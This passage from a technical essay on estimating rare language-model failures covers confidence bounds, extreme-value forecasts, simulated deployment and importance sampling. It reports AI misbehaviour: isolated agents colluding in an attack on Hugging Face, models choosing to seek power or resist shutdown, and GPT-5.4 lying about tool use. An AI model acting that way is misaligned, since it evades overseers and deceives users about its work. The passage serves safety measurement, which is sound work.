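| 3 | 0.62 to 8.8 | 7.8 million |
| 10 | 4.8 to 18.4 | 17.0 million |

The first row has 3.7 instead of 3 because the interval leaves 2.5% on each side, while the rule of three puts the whole 5% on one side. The last column follows the rule of three.

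A developer has to choose the number of tests in advance. One who plans 3 million tests might see a single failure and continue to 4.7 million, hoping to see no more. A system with a true failure rate of one in a million would pass the original test 5% of the time, but 7.6% of the time with this second chance.

In Redwood's injury experiment, the baseline classifier missed two of 2,447 injuries. The exact confidence interval for its false negative rate is 0.01% to 0.30%. With the classifier's other figures held fixed, the failure rate after filtering would be between about 0.0003% and 0.01%.

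Ziegler and colleagues reported an interval of 0 to 0.0070% because they used the bootstrap, which draws many new data sets from the observed data and recalculates the failure rate for each. About 13% of these data sets contain neither of the two failures, so the interval starts at zero, although a system that has failed twice can't have a failure rate of zero. The upper end is probably too low, because the new data sets can only repeat the failures already found and can't include a rarer, worse kind that the test missed.

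### Redwood's estimate for a filtered generator

Redwood's test set contained random prompts with one completion each. Estimating the filtered system's failure rate as the share of accepted completions that describe an injury gives too little weight to violent prompts, because the real system redraws after each rejection and so completes violent prompts almost as often as calm ones.

An invented example shows how large the error can be. Let 90% of prompts be calm, with 80% of their completions accepted and no failures. For the other 10%, which are violent, the filter accepts 10% of completions, and one completion in 1,000 is an injury that it accepts by mistake. Among all accepted completions, the share of failures is

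(0.1 × 0.001) / (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1) ≈ 0.014%.

With redrawing, the accepted completion for a violent prompt has a 0.001/0.1, or 1%, chance of being a failure. Violent prompts are a tenth of the total, so the true failure rate is 0.1%, about seven times the obvious estimate.

Ziegler and colleagues corrected for this by weighting each prompt. If a(x) is the probability that the filter accepts a completion for prompt x, the weight is w(x) = 1/a(x), and the estimated failure rate is

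F = Σ w(x) c(x, y) / Σ w(x),

with both sums over the completions that the filter accepted. A prompt with a 10% acceptance rate appears among them only a tenth as often as it should, so each appearance counts ten times.

To estimate a(x), the researchers generated 100 more completions for each prompt and counted how many the classifier accepted. These completions didn't need labels, because the estimate depends only on whether the classifier accepts them. The weights ran from 1 to 100. The true weight can't exceed 100, because the system stops after 100 draws, but 100 samples may be too few to measure a very low acceptance rate. If the classifier accepts one completion in 200, a sample of 100 contains no accepted completions 61% of the time. Ziegler and colleagues acknowledge that the estimator is slightly biased for such reasons.

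The weights also make the result sensitive to single failures. The total weight is about 100,000, roughly one for each prompt, so at the baseline classifier's reported rate of 0.0030%, its two failures had a combined weight of only about 3. One more failure on a prompt with a weight of 100 would have raised the estimate to about 0.1%. Ziegler and colleagues thought their intervals were too narrow because the test had probably missed a few failures with high weights.

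The three classifiers that each missed two injuries had different estimated failure rates almost entirely because their failures happened to follow prompts with different weights.

### When the judge makes mistakes

Borderline sentences made Redwood's human labels uncertain. A misunderstanding with a vendor made this worse by removing the "unsure" option from the test, so labellers had to mark such sentences yes or no.

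Developers can test far more outputs if a language model or classifier judges them, but its errors then affect the result. Let s be the share of real failures that the judge catches. If people recheck everything it flags and find no failures, the upper bound on F becomes

3 / (s × n).

A judge that catches 80% of failures raises the number of clean tests needed from 3 million to 3.75 million, and one that catches half raises it to 6 million. If the judge never detects some kind of failure, no number of tests can show that this kind is rare.

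False alarms cause the opposite error. Consider 10 million outputs from a system that fails once in a million, with a judge that catches 80% of failures and wrongly flags 0.1% of acceptable outputs:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Real failures | 8 | 2 |
| Acceptable outputs | 10,000 | About 9.99 million |

Without rechecking, the estimated failure rate would be about 0.1%, a thousand times too high. People could recheck all 10,008 flagged outputs for about $3,300 at Redwood's price, compared with $3.3 million to label the full 10 million. If they made no mistakes, they would find eight failures, and the estimate would be 0.8 in a million, or 20% too low. But the rechecking has to be extremely accurate, because reviewers who wrongly confirmed one false alarm in 1,000 would count ten false alarms as failures, in addition to the eight real ones.

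Dividing by s corrects the underestimate, but s is hard to measure. A developer could run the judge on 100 known failures, and if it caught 80, the exact 95% interval for s would be 71% to 87%. However, these failures may be known because they are easy to recognise, and the judge would then do worse on the rest. Checking a random sample of unflagged outputs would avoid this bias, but the sample would have to be very large because missed failures are so rare. In the table's example, a sample of 10,000 unflagged outputs would have only a 0.2% chance of containing either of the two missed failures.

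Software engineers have faced the same limit. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) wrote that faster and cheaper computers had made very extensive simulated testing feasible since their earlier paper. They argued that confidence then depends more on whether one can completely trust the test equipment and the "oracle", the procedure that decides whether each result is correct.

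### Tests that are not independent

Developers often enlarge a test set by rewording the same requests. A set of 3 million prompts might contain 100 versions of each of 30,000 requests. If a model that fails on one version of a request always fails on the other 99, the set contains only 30,000 independent tests. The upper bound is then one in 10,000, a hundred times higher than it would be with 3 million independent tests.

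A formula from survey statistics covers the cases in between. With m versions of each request and a correlation ρ between failures on two versions of the same request, the effective number of tests is approximately

n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

At a correlation of 0.1, the 3 million prompts provide about as much information as 275,000 independent ones, and the upper bound is about one in 92,000. Drawing many outputs from a single prompt has a similar drawback because it measures that prompt's elicitation probability well but reveals little about other prompts. A fixed number of labels is therefore usually most informative with one output per prompt.

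Copies of a model can also fail together. In July 2026, roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that the company had meant to isolate found a way to communicate. According to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) puts the number of agents on the task at tens of thousands, so at most a few percent of them joined the attack. That rate would be a poor guide to the next run, which might contain no attack or a much larger one. For estimating how often such attacks happen, the 700 agents are closer to one failure than to 700.

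Developers may also test two safeguards separately and multiply their miss rates, since measuring a rate of one in 1,000 takes only a few thousand tests. Butler and Finelli examined this shortcut for aircraft, where several teams write separate versions of a program and the computer takes a majority vote. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, and each version failed on an average of 0.07% of them.

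Knight and Leveson could detect the correlation between errors only because failures were this common. Butler and Finelli imagine program versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If their errors were independent, two versions would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If the true rate were once in 10 million hours, a test lasting 100 years would still probably show no joint failure, and engineers might wrongly conclude that the errors were independent. Experiments therefore can't establish independence for very reliable systems, though they can disprove it for unreliable ones. To show that a model and its filter fail together less than once in a million outputs, a developer still needs about 3 million clean tests of the combination.

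### Evidence from outside the test

The rule of three doesn't account for any good reasons to expect a system to work. The Bayesian rule with a flat starting belief is even less favorable to the system. It treats every failure rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely, so the starting chance of a rate below one in a million is only one in a million. Few people would start from that belief about a system built specifically to avoid failures.

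Starting with more confidence in a system can greatly reduce the number of tests needed. Suppose a system either never fails or fails once in a million outputs, and a developer wants to be 95% sure that it never fails. A developer who starts out 50% sure needs about 2.9 million clean tests, one who starts out 90% sure needs about 750,000, and one who starts out 95% sure needs none. The last case shows the danger of relying on a starting belief, because the conclusion rests entirely on it.

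Littlewood and Strigini (1993) doubted that developers could usually justify such strong beliefs. A method's good record offers some support. But if the method has succeeded in all n earlier projects and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2), or 92% after ten successes. Even this is optimistic for language models, because each new model may differ from earlier ones in important ways and nobody has confirmed that the earlier ones reached a failure rate of one in a million.

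An argument from a system's design can be stronger when the design makes a failure impossible instead of unlikely. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini wrote that good development practice is better evidence for the "probability of perfection", the chance that a program contains no relevant fault, than for any particular failure rate. A language model is a poor candidate for perfection because it gives some probability to almost every output. A better candidate is the fairly simple program that denies an agent's account permission to delete a company's backups. Engineers can inspect that program, and they don't have to estimate how often the model will try to delete them.

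Some engineers reject all numerical claims about design faults because they think the numbers are impossible to establish and make it easy for people to deceive themselves. Littlewood and Strigini reply that uncertainty remains whether or not anyone puts a number on it, and that a calculation showing weak grounds for confidence is useful. They also deny having set a fixed limit to what testing can prove, although others often say they set it at about one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 uses. The limit depends on the system, the other evidence and the money available for tests.

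Another response is to require less of the software. The 1993 paper cites guidelines for the British nuclear industry under which nobody could assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant that needed greater safety had to have separate protection. A language model developer could do the same. Ruling out a failure rate of one in 10,000 takes only 30,000 clean tests, with labels costing about $10,000. The other safeguards would then have to prevent nearly all of the remaining failures from causing serious harm, including those that the model's training and filter are most likely to miss.

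## Can rare failures be predicted from common ones?

Developers can predict some rare failures by measuring how a model behaves where failures are more common and extending the trend. Anthropic used at most 1,000 prompts to forecast how dangerous the worst prompt among tens of thousands would be, and its forecasts were within a factor of ten about 72% of the time. The method depends on rare failures following the same pattern as common ones. When other researchers tried it on toxic prompts from real users, its forecasts were too low for all eleven models they tested.

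### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

A prompt's elicitation probability p(x), its chance of causing a failure on a single try, measures risk that a clean test doesn't show. A prompt that causes a failure once in 1,000 tries and one that does so once in a trillion will probably both pass a single test, but the first is much more concerning. Anthropic measures these probabilities for a small set of prompts and uses the highest ones to forecast the highest in a much larger set.

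The method converts each probability p into a score, using natural logarithms:

ψ = −log(−log p).

It then relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima such as the worst flood in a century. For many distributions, the maximum of a large sample approximately follows one of three standard forms. Anthropic assumes one of these, the Gumbel distribution. If S(ψ) is the share of prompts that score above ψ, this assumption makes log S(ψ) nearly a straight line at high scores:

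log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b, where a is negative.

Anthropic fits a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. Let Q(n) be the score that one prompt in n exceeds, which is roughly the highest score to expect among n prompts. Since S is 1/n at that score,

Q(n) = −(log n + b)/a.

Suppose a test of 1,000 prompts gives a = −3.32 and b = −14.56. For 100,000 prompts, log n is 11.51, so the forecast score is about −0.92. Converting it back gives p = exp(−exp(0.92)), or about 8%. The same line gives these values for other numbers of prompts:

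| Prompts | Score | −log p | Highest elicitation probability to expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −3.00 | 20 | 2 in a billion |
| 1,000 | −2.30 | 10 | 45 in a million |
| 10,000 | −1.61 | 5 | 0.7% |
| 100,000 | −0.92 | 2.5 | 8% |

In this example, −log p halves each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. A developer who tried each of the 1,000 test prompts once would almost certainly see no failure, but among 100,000 prompts, the one most likely to cause a failure would do so about one time in 12.

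In this example, the line also shows that about one prompt in 7 million would cause a failure more than half the time. Anthropic also uses the forecast probabilities to estimate the chance of at least one failure when the model replies once to each of n prompts.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Anthropic's main tests covered instructions for 10 dangerous chemicals and information about 9 biological subjects. For each chemical or subject, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 prompts. The researchers discarded any prompt that contained a keyword from the answer. They usually measured the probability of one exact harmful sentence, or of a keyword within it, because this can be calculated from the tested model's token probabilities without generating replies. This measure misses replies that give the same information in different words.

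They compared the method with a baseline that fits a normal distribution to all the scores, so it extrapolates from typical prompts as well as extreme ones. The table gives average errors in orders of magnitude, so 1 means a factor of ten:

| Quantity forecast | Anthropic's method | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability of the harmful sentence | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts above a chosen keyword probability | 0.8 | 3.7 |
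| Chance of at least one harmful sentence | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The forecasts in the first row use between 100 and 1,000 test prompts to predict behavior on 10,000 to 90,000 others. The average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50, although 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude. Forecasts were more accurate with larger tests, and 86% of those made from 900 prompts for 90,000 others were within a factor of ten. The method underestimated the probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline. Underestimates matter because they give false reassurance.

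A more realistic experiment used replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers generated 100 replies to each of 10,000 prompts, or 500 each when failures were scarce, and counted those that contained the keyword. The average error in predicting the highest probability was 0.17 orders of magnitude, a factor of 1.5. Assuming that the highest probability in the test would not rise gave an error of 0.47, a factor of 3. But sampling this way requires a million replies or more, and 100 replies per prompt can rarely distinguish an elicitation probability of one in 10,000 from zero.

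Anthropic also tested whether different system prompts, the instructions that set a model up for a particular job, would lead Claude 3.5 Sonnet to choose misaligned actions. It used about 100,000 system prompts and 107 two-option questions about the model seeking power, resisting shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. The forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned choice were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the baseline. The advantage was smaller, with errors of 0.14 and 0.18, when no system prompt in the test made the misaligned choice more likely than not, which is mainly when a developer needs a forecast.

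Anthropic checked forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude, but going from 1,000 test prompts to a billion queries would take six. The researchers expect the method to extend that far but have not tested it. Even if the trend is perfectly straight, fitting a line to ten points leaves a lot of uncertainty, because chance alone can easily change the slope by 30%. In the worked example, a slope 30% lower or higher would change the 8% forecast to about 2% or 19%.

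### When the line gives false reassurance

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tested the method independently and analysed its errors. With ten points, the usual fitting method makes the line rise too steeply on average, so forecasts tend to be too high. This fits Anthropic's results, in which only about a third of forecasts were too low. But the true tail can also bend, and if risk grows faster than the line among the rarest prompts, the forecast will be too low.

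A rare failure that differs in kind from the common ones is a more serious problem. Suppose one prompt in 100 million contains an unusual request that a model almost always obeys. A test of a million prompts has a 1% chance of including one, while ten billion queries would include about 100. The scores of ordinary prompts may contain no information about this request, in which case fitting a better curve to them would not help.

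Schwarzer and Niekum used toxic prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and measured the probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven open models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, they used 250 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 2,050 others, and the forecast was about 60 times too low. A forecast can therefore fail badly even when it covers only about eight times as many prompts as it was based on.

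*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports a more favourable result. Its test used 25 paraphrases of each of 309 harmful requests, and randomly assigned 30% of the 7,725 prompts to an evaluation set and 70% to a set of unseen queries. Almost every request has versions in both sets, and the unseen set is only 2.3 times as large as the evaluation set, so the test provides little evidence about new kinds of request or much larger deployments.

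Anthropic's method also assumes that prompts after release come from the same distribution as the test prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum broke this assumption in a game where a model has to keep a password secret. When they tested only the mildest family of attacks and then deployed the model against the others, the squared forecast error rose more than fourfold.

Their solution is to train the model so that its worst failures are easier to forecast. They repeatedly divide a large set of prompts into a small test set and a larger simulated deployment, then adjust the model to reduce the forecast error. In the password game, this cut the squared error on new passwords about 60-fold. An early version improved the forecasts by making the model worse, raising the highest leak probability from about 11% to over 50%, so they blocked the part of each update that would raise a prompt's risk score. A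 gentler version cut the squared error on toxic WildChat prompts about threefold. But training needs examples of the dangerous prompts, so it can't be relied on to fix a kind of failure that nobody has found.

### Extrapolating from a less safe model

Developers can also extrapolate between two versions of a model. A copy without safety training may often comply with a request that the released model almost always refuses. Pernice and Aranguri use this difference in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (2026), where a rollout is one complete reply. They gradually shift a mix of the two versions toward the released model and track the failure rate as it falls.

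They used Qwen 3 4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, and an "abliterated" copy, from which somebody had removed the internal direction associated with refusing. Before choosing each token, a language model computes raw scores called logits, which a softmax turns into probabilities. The method mixes the logits of the two versions:

mixed logits = α × original + (1 − α) × abliterated.

The mixture is the abliterated model at α = 0 and the original at α = 1. Pernice and Aranguri found that once the compliance rate is below 50%, its logarithm falls roughly in a straight line as α rises. The formula partly explains this, because it makes the log-probability of a single token change linearly with α, apart from a term that keeps the probabilities adding up to 1. But compliance can take many forms, each with many tokens, so the formula doesn't guarantee a straight line.

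Suppose a mixture complies with a request 30% of the time at α = 0.4 and 3% of the time at α = 0.6. The rate falls tenfold for every 0.2 increase in α, so the forecast for the original model (α = 1) is 0.03%. To find where to start, the method generates ten replies at each step of 0.05, working down from α = 0.95 until at least half comply. It then raises α again, generating up to 100 replies at each step, and stops when none comply. This would take roughly 900 replies in the example. The same number of replies from the original model would contain an average of 0.27 failures.

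Pernice and Aranguri report that their method sorted prompts as well as direct sampling did with up to 30 times fewer replies, but this doesn't mean that its estimated rates are equally accurate. They started with 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark, and kept those the original model never complied with in 100 replies. They divided these into requests that succeeded at least once in 100,000 replies and requests that never did. They then scored each method by AUROC, which is how often it gave a higher estimate to a randomly chosen request from the first group than to one from the second.

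Direct sampling does poorly on AUROC because a small sample contains no failures for most requests, so it can't rank them. AUROC depends only on ranking, so a method that overestimated every rate tenfold would score the same as a perfect one. How requests are sorted into the two groups also depends on the judge, GPT-5.4-mini. If it wrongly marked one refusal in 100,000 as compliance, about 63% of the requests that never succeeded would end up in the wrong group.

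The line could bend between the last measured mixture and the original model. In the example, suppose the model also misreads the request as harmless once in 1,000 replies at every value of α. At α = 0.6 this would raise the compliance rate only from 3% to about 3.1%, but the original model's true rate would be 0.13% instead of 0.03%, so the forecast would be less than a quarter of the true rate.

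The method also requires the less safe model to share the failure. Removing refusals makes a model answer harmful requests, but may not make it more likely to sabotage a company's backups. The method estimates the failure rate for particular prompts, so it can't predict what will happen when users send different ones. Pernice and Aranguri suggest applying it to a whole testing process, such as an automated search for harmful replies, but they report results only for fixed prompts.

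Goodfire, the AI research company where Aranguri works, has a related technique that exaggerates the difference between two models. In models fine-tuned partly on bad medical advice, the technique made harmful replies to an unrelated prompt 10 to 300 times as common. It makes rare behaviour easier to find but does not estimate how often the unmodified model produces that behaviour.

### Forecasting from past conversations

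OpenAI has tried to predict failure rates by replaying real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took past ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying information and everything after a chosen user message, and had a new model write the next reply. Another model graded the replies, and the researchers used the share with each kind of failure to forecast how often the new model would fail that way after release.

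This approach needs no assumption about the shape of a tail, but it can measure only failures that are common enough to appear in the sample. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their main forecasts before looking at the real results, although they later corrected some errors in the comparison. These are some of the rates per 100,000 replies:

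| Behaviour | Previous model | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25 | 16 | 16 |
| Hateful content | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Fabricated facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

Across three releases, most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the actual values. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was on "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browsing tool as a calculator while pretending to have searched for something. That forecast was 21 times too low.

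The simulation's forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. But they were more accurate in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least half. Across the three releases, the simulation also correctly predicted the direction of 12 out of 13 such changes in disallowed content, while OpenAI's older tests, built from prompts that had caused failures before, correctly predicted seven.

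Changes in what users asked caused less error than differences between the simulation and the real service. Williams and colleagues estimate that with a perfectly realistic simulation, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. Realistic prompts gave the model few clues that it was being tested. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of simulated conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and at least 98.9% of each group of traditional tests.

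Outside researchers don't have OpenAI's private traffic, so the company also tried WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error was a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for recent private traffic. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) found much larger errors for behaviours related to tools and long tasks, which are uncommon in these old chats.

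AI agents are harder to simulate because their actions depend on files, networks and other programs. Letting an unreleased model act on real systems could cause the harm that developers want to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had a language model imitate the responses of these systems, using the original session and a copy of the code as references. They tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. When another model was asked to pick the real session from a pair, it chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Failure rates in the simulation were also similar to those in real sessions.

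OpenAI has started to use these simulations in its safety reviews, according to its paper *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). They are useful for failures that happen a few times in 100,000 replies, but a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling conversations that are likely to cause failures and correcting for the oversampling. This could still miss a failure that depends on a new ability, because users of the old model had no reason to make requests that require that ability.

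## Can sampling be steered toward rare failures?

Developers can estimate how often a model produces a rare failure without waiting for it to fail. They sample from a second model that fails often and give each failure less weight to correct for the difference. This technique, called importance sampling, has given estimates mostly within about a factor of ten of the true probability for events as rare as one in a billion, but those events were particular words appearing in short texts. For harmful replies, researchers have checked it only for probabilities down to about one in 10,000. If the second model never produces one kind of failure, the estimate is too low, and its margin of error doesn't account for the missing failures.

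### Reweighting samples from another model

Let μ be the elicitation probability of a prompt x for the target model, the one under test. If the target gives output y the probability p(y|x), then

μ = Σ p(y|x) c(x, y), summed over all outputs y.

Let a second model, called the proposal, give the same output the probability q(y|x). Multiplying and dividing each term by q(y|x) leaves the sum unchanged:

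μ = Σ q(y|x) × [p(y|x)/q(y|x)] × c(x, y).

The sum is now an average over the proposal's outputs, so a developer can estimate it by drawing n outputs from the proposal, checking which ones fail, and averaging w(y) c(x, y), where w(y) = p(y|x)/q(y|x) is the weight of output y. If the proposal produces a certain insult 1,000 times as often as the target does, each occurrence counts as a thousandth of a failure. Unlike extrapolation from a less safe model, this method doesn't assume a trend. Formally, it requires only that the proposal give some probability to every failure the target can produce.

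Suppose the true failure rate is one in 10,000 and the developer can draw only 500 samples. Sampling from the target would produce 0.05 failures on average, and none 95% of the time. Any failure would make the estimate at least 20 times the true rate. The relative error, meaning the standard deviation of the estimate divided by the true value, is 447%.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, give a formula that shows how much a proposal can help:

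variance of the estimate = (μ²/n) × [(1 − r)/r + D/r].

Here r is the share of the proposal's outputs that fail, and D measures how unevenly the proposal amplifies different failures. If s_p(y) is output y's share of the target's failures and s_q(y) is its share of the proposal's failures, then D = Σ s_p(y)²/s_q(y) − 1, where the sum is over failing outputs. D is zero when the proposal makes every failure more common by the same factor.

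Suppose half of the target's failures are insults and half are threats. With 500 samples, the formula gives:

| Source of the samples | Relative error |
|---|---|
| The target itself | 447% |
| A proposal that fails half the time and amplifies all failures equally | 4.5% |
| A proposal that fails half the time, with 99.8% of its failures insults | 71% |

Plain sampling would need 5 million outputs to match the 4.5% relative error. The last proposal is much less useful because it produces a threat only once in 1,000 outputs, so each threat has about 500 times the weight of an insult. In 61% of tests, the 500 samples would contain no threats, and the estimate would be about half the true rate. In another 30%, they would contain exactly one, and the estimate would be about 50% too high. Making the proposal fail more often would not solve this, because the relative error would be 50% even if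 it failed every time with the same mix of insults and threats.

The best possible proposal would produce only failures, in the same proportions as the target. Its estimates would have no error, but constructing it exactly would require knowing μ.

Long outputs make uneven weights hard to avoid, because an output's weight is the product of its tokens' weights. If the proposal gives every token of a 100-token reply 10% less probability than the target does, the reply's weight is about 38,000.

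### Steering a model toward harmful replies

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* uses a steered copy of the target model as the proposal. Steering shifts the numbers a model computes internally as it writes, which changes how it tends to respond without retraining. Stronger steering makes harmful replies more common but also makes the importance weights more uneven.

Two adjustments limit the weights. At each token, the software can mix the steered model's probabilities with the target's. It can also switch to the unsteered target after the first few tokens. The rest of the reply then doesn't affect the weight, because both probabilities come from the same model. With an equal mix and a switch after ten tokens, no weight can exceed 2¹⁰, or 1,024.

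The researchers chose the steering strength, the mix and the switching point by generating trial replies with random settings and estimating which settings came closest to the best possible proposal. They used a tenth of their requests for this, then kept the same settings for every request. RePULSe trains its second model with a calculation similar to the one used to choose these settings.

They tested five open models on 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public benchmark, without any jailbreaks. First they used plain sampling to find out how often a model that seems safe gives a harmful reply if asked repeatedly. The table gives the share of requests that drew at least one harmful reply:

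| Model | One reply, always choosing the likeliest token | 10,000 randomly sampled replies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

A small fine-tuned model judged the replies, and its false alarms may account for some of the increase.

The researchers then estimated each request's elicitation probability from 1,000 steered replies. Most of the estimates were close to the rates counted in 10,000 replies from plain sampling. The researchers report that 500 samples are enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000, and that the method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling. That figure comes from comparing 500 or 1,000 replies per request with 10,000, so it doesn't include the work of choosing the settings.

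The same researchers also measured sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and hallucination (inventing facts) in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, using 20 leading questions for each. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for sycophancy, the rarer behavior.

The plain counts are a weak check on the lowest rates. One failure in 10,000 replies is consistent with a true rate between about one in 400,000 and one in 1,800. The researchers also left out requests with no failures in the plain sample. A request with a true rate of one in 100,000 would therefore enter the comparison only about 10% of the time, and its plain estimate would then be at least ten times too high.

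Importance sampling still produces estimates far below this range. For a request about how to make someone feel inferior because of their gender, the estimate for Phi-4 was five in a trillion. For a paraphrase, it was 1.5 in 1,000. The wording may change the risk 300-million-fold, or the first estimate may be far too low because the steered model rarely writes the kind of harmful reply the target model would give. Plain sampling can't settle this because it would take trillions of replies.

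High estimates are easier to check. For each of 100 requests, the researchers took the paraphrase with the highest estimate and sampled up to 200 replies from the unsteered model. When sampled 100 times per prompt, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful reply to 61% of these paraphrases, compared with 11% of the original requests. The researchers had therefore used importance sampling to find more dangerous wordings, which is useful even if the lowest estimates are wrong.

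### Training a proposal for much rarer events

Steering requires examples of the behaviour, which may not exist for an event that happens once in a billion outputs. Yang and colleagues instead train a copy of the target model to serve as the proposal. Their method, iterative unalignment, needs a score that varies smoothly even among outputs that don't contain the event. If the event is the appearance of a certain word, the score is the average log-probability that the model gives the word at each step, so training can make progress before the word has ever appeared.

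A penalty on the KL divergence of the proposal from the target makes the proposal less likely to concentrate on a few easy ways to produce the event. The software strengthens the penalty when the observed weights become too uneven and relaxes it when they are even enough.

Yang and colleagues mainly tested words because they could establish each word's true probability. At each step of an ordinary output, the target model assigns the word some probability, even if it produces a different one. Summing these probabilities up to the word's first appearance gives an unbiased estimate from every output, including those without the word. The rarest word in the Gemma-2 tests had a probability of 1.08 in a billion, and about a million outputs gave an estimate with a relative error of 1.3%. Counting the word's appearances instead would take about 100 billion outputs to reach a 10% error.

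The tests covered 319 events in GPT-2 Small and a 2.6-billion-parameter version of Gemma-2, with outputs of 10 to 50 tokens. The table shows how many samples GPT-2 needed for 95% of estimates to fall within a factor of ten of the truth, for outputs of 10 tokens. The first row gives geometric means over ten words:

| Event | True probability | Plain samples | Samples from the proposal | Total computation, including training |
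|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rare word | 10 to 100 in a billion | 87 million | 349 | About 1,750 times less |
| "the", "was" and "connect", in that order | 1.25 in a million | 2.4 million | 1,152 | 35 times less |
| The same three words in any order | 3.7 in a million | 805,000 | 4,096 | 11 times less |
| "the", "was" and "and", in that order | 2.6 in 1,000 | 1,156 | 96 | 59 times more |

For the first row, plain sampling would take about four and a half days on a single graphics processor, while training the proposal and sampling from it would take less than four minutes. For common events, training the proposal takes far more computation than it saves. The method also needed more samples for the larger model, about 1,445 for words in the same probability range.

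The closest of these events to a real safety failure was text that a simple classifier rated as profane. GPT-2 produced such text about once in 12,000 samples. Sampling from the proposal required 64 samples, compared with 34,858 for plain sampling. But based on the measured running times, training the proposal took longer than generating all 34,858 plain samples.

To estimate the probability of a real failure this way, developers would need a suitable score. Yang and colleagues imagine an agent that gains extra permissions and then deletes data, and suggest a score based on the delete command alone. This score would also favour harmless attempts to delete data without the permissions, but these only waste samples. A score that covered just one way of deleting data would be worse, because training would miss the others. In a preliminary test with words, the error grew as the score matched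 the event less closely. Nobody has verified the method on agents, whose outputs can be thousands of tokens long.

### When the proposal misses a kind of failure

Suppose the proposal in the earlier example writes threats only once in a billion outputs. A sample of 500 would almost certainly contain about 250 insults and no threats. The estimate would be one in 20,000, half the true rate of one in 10,000, but its calculated relative error would be only 4.5%. If threats made up 99% of the target's failures, the estimate would be 100 times too low, with the same calculated error.

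The estimate is still unbiased, but this only means that it is correct on average over many repeated tests. About once in 2 million tests, a threat would appear with a weight of 50,000 and push the estimated probability to about 100, even though a probability cannot exceed 1. These rare overestimates balance the underestimates in all the other tests, so a developer who runs the test once will almost certainly get an underestimate.

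Yang and colleagues monitor the weights with the effective sample size, which for the observed failures is

(Σ w)² / Σ w².

For 250 insults with equal weights, the effective sample size is 250. In the milder case, where the proposal writes a threat once in 1,000 outputs, a single threat would reduce it to about 2. That drop is a clear warning, but until a threat appears, the effective sample size looks perfect. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the observed weights can't be used to tell whether the proposal covers failures it hasn't produced.

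Some measures of accuracy also reward underestimates. A common one is the average squared relative error, which is 20 for plain sampling with 500 outputs and a true rate of one in 10,000. A method that always estimated zero would have an error of only 1. In one of Yang and colleagues' comparisons, the word with the largest apparent improvement had the worst estimates, which were widely scattered and mostly too low. Yang and colleagues therefore measure errors in orders of magnitude and treat an estimate of zero as an infinite error.

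They also tested a method by Dorman and colleagues that repeatedly rewrites the end of an output and favours changes that bring the event closer. It worked for the two most common of five words but never found the other three, so it estimated their probability as zero. Yang and colleagues warn that such a search can pass the standard tests for convergence without finding the event.

Developers can reduce the risk of missing a kind of failure by building several proposals in different ways. A missed kind usually makes an estimate too low, so if the estimates disagree, the highest deserves the most attention. Agreement is weaker evidence, since every proposal may have missed the same kind. Developers can also check user reports for kinds of failure that the proposal never produces. If they find one, the estimate is probably too low.

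### Subset simulation

A customer who can only send prompts and read replies can't calculate the weights. For this situation, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) offer RareTrap in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*. It searches over prompts rather than over possible replies to one prompt. In most of the tests, the model always chose the most likely token, so the same prompt always got the same reply. RareTrap therefore estimates the share of prompts that cause a failure.

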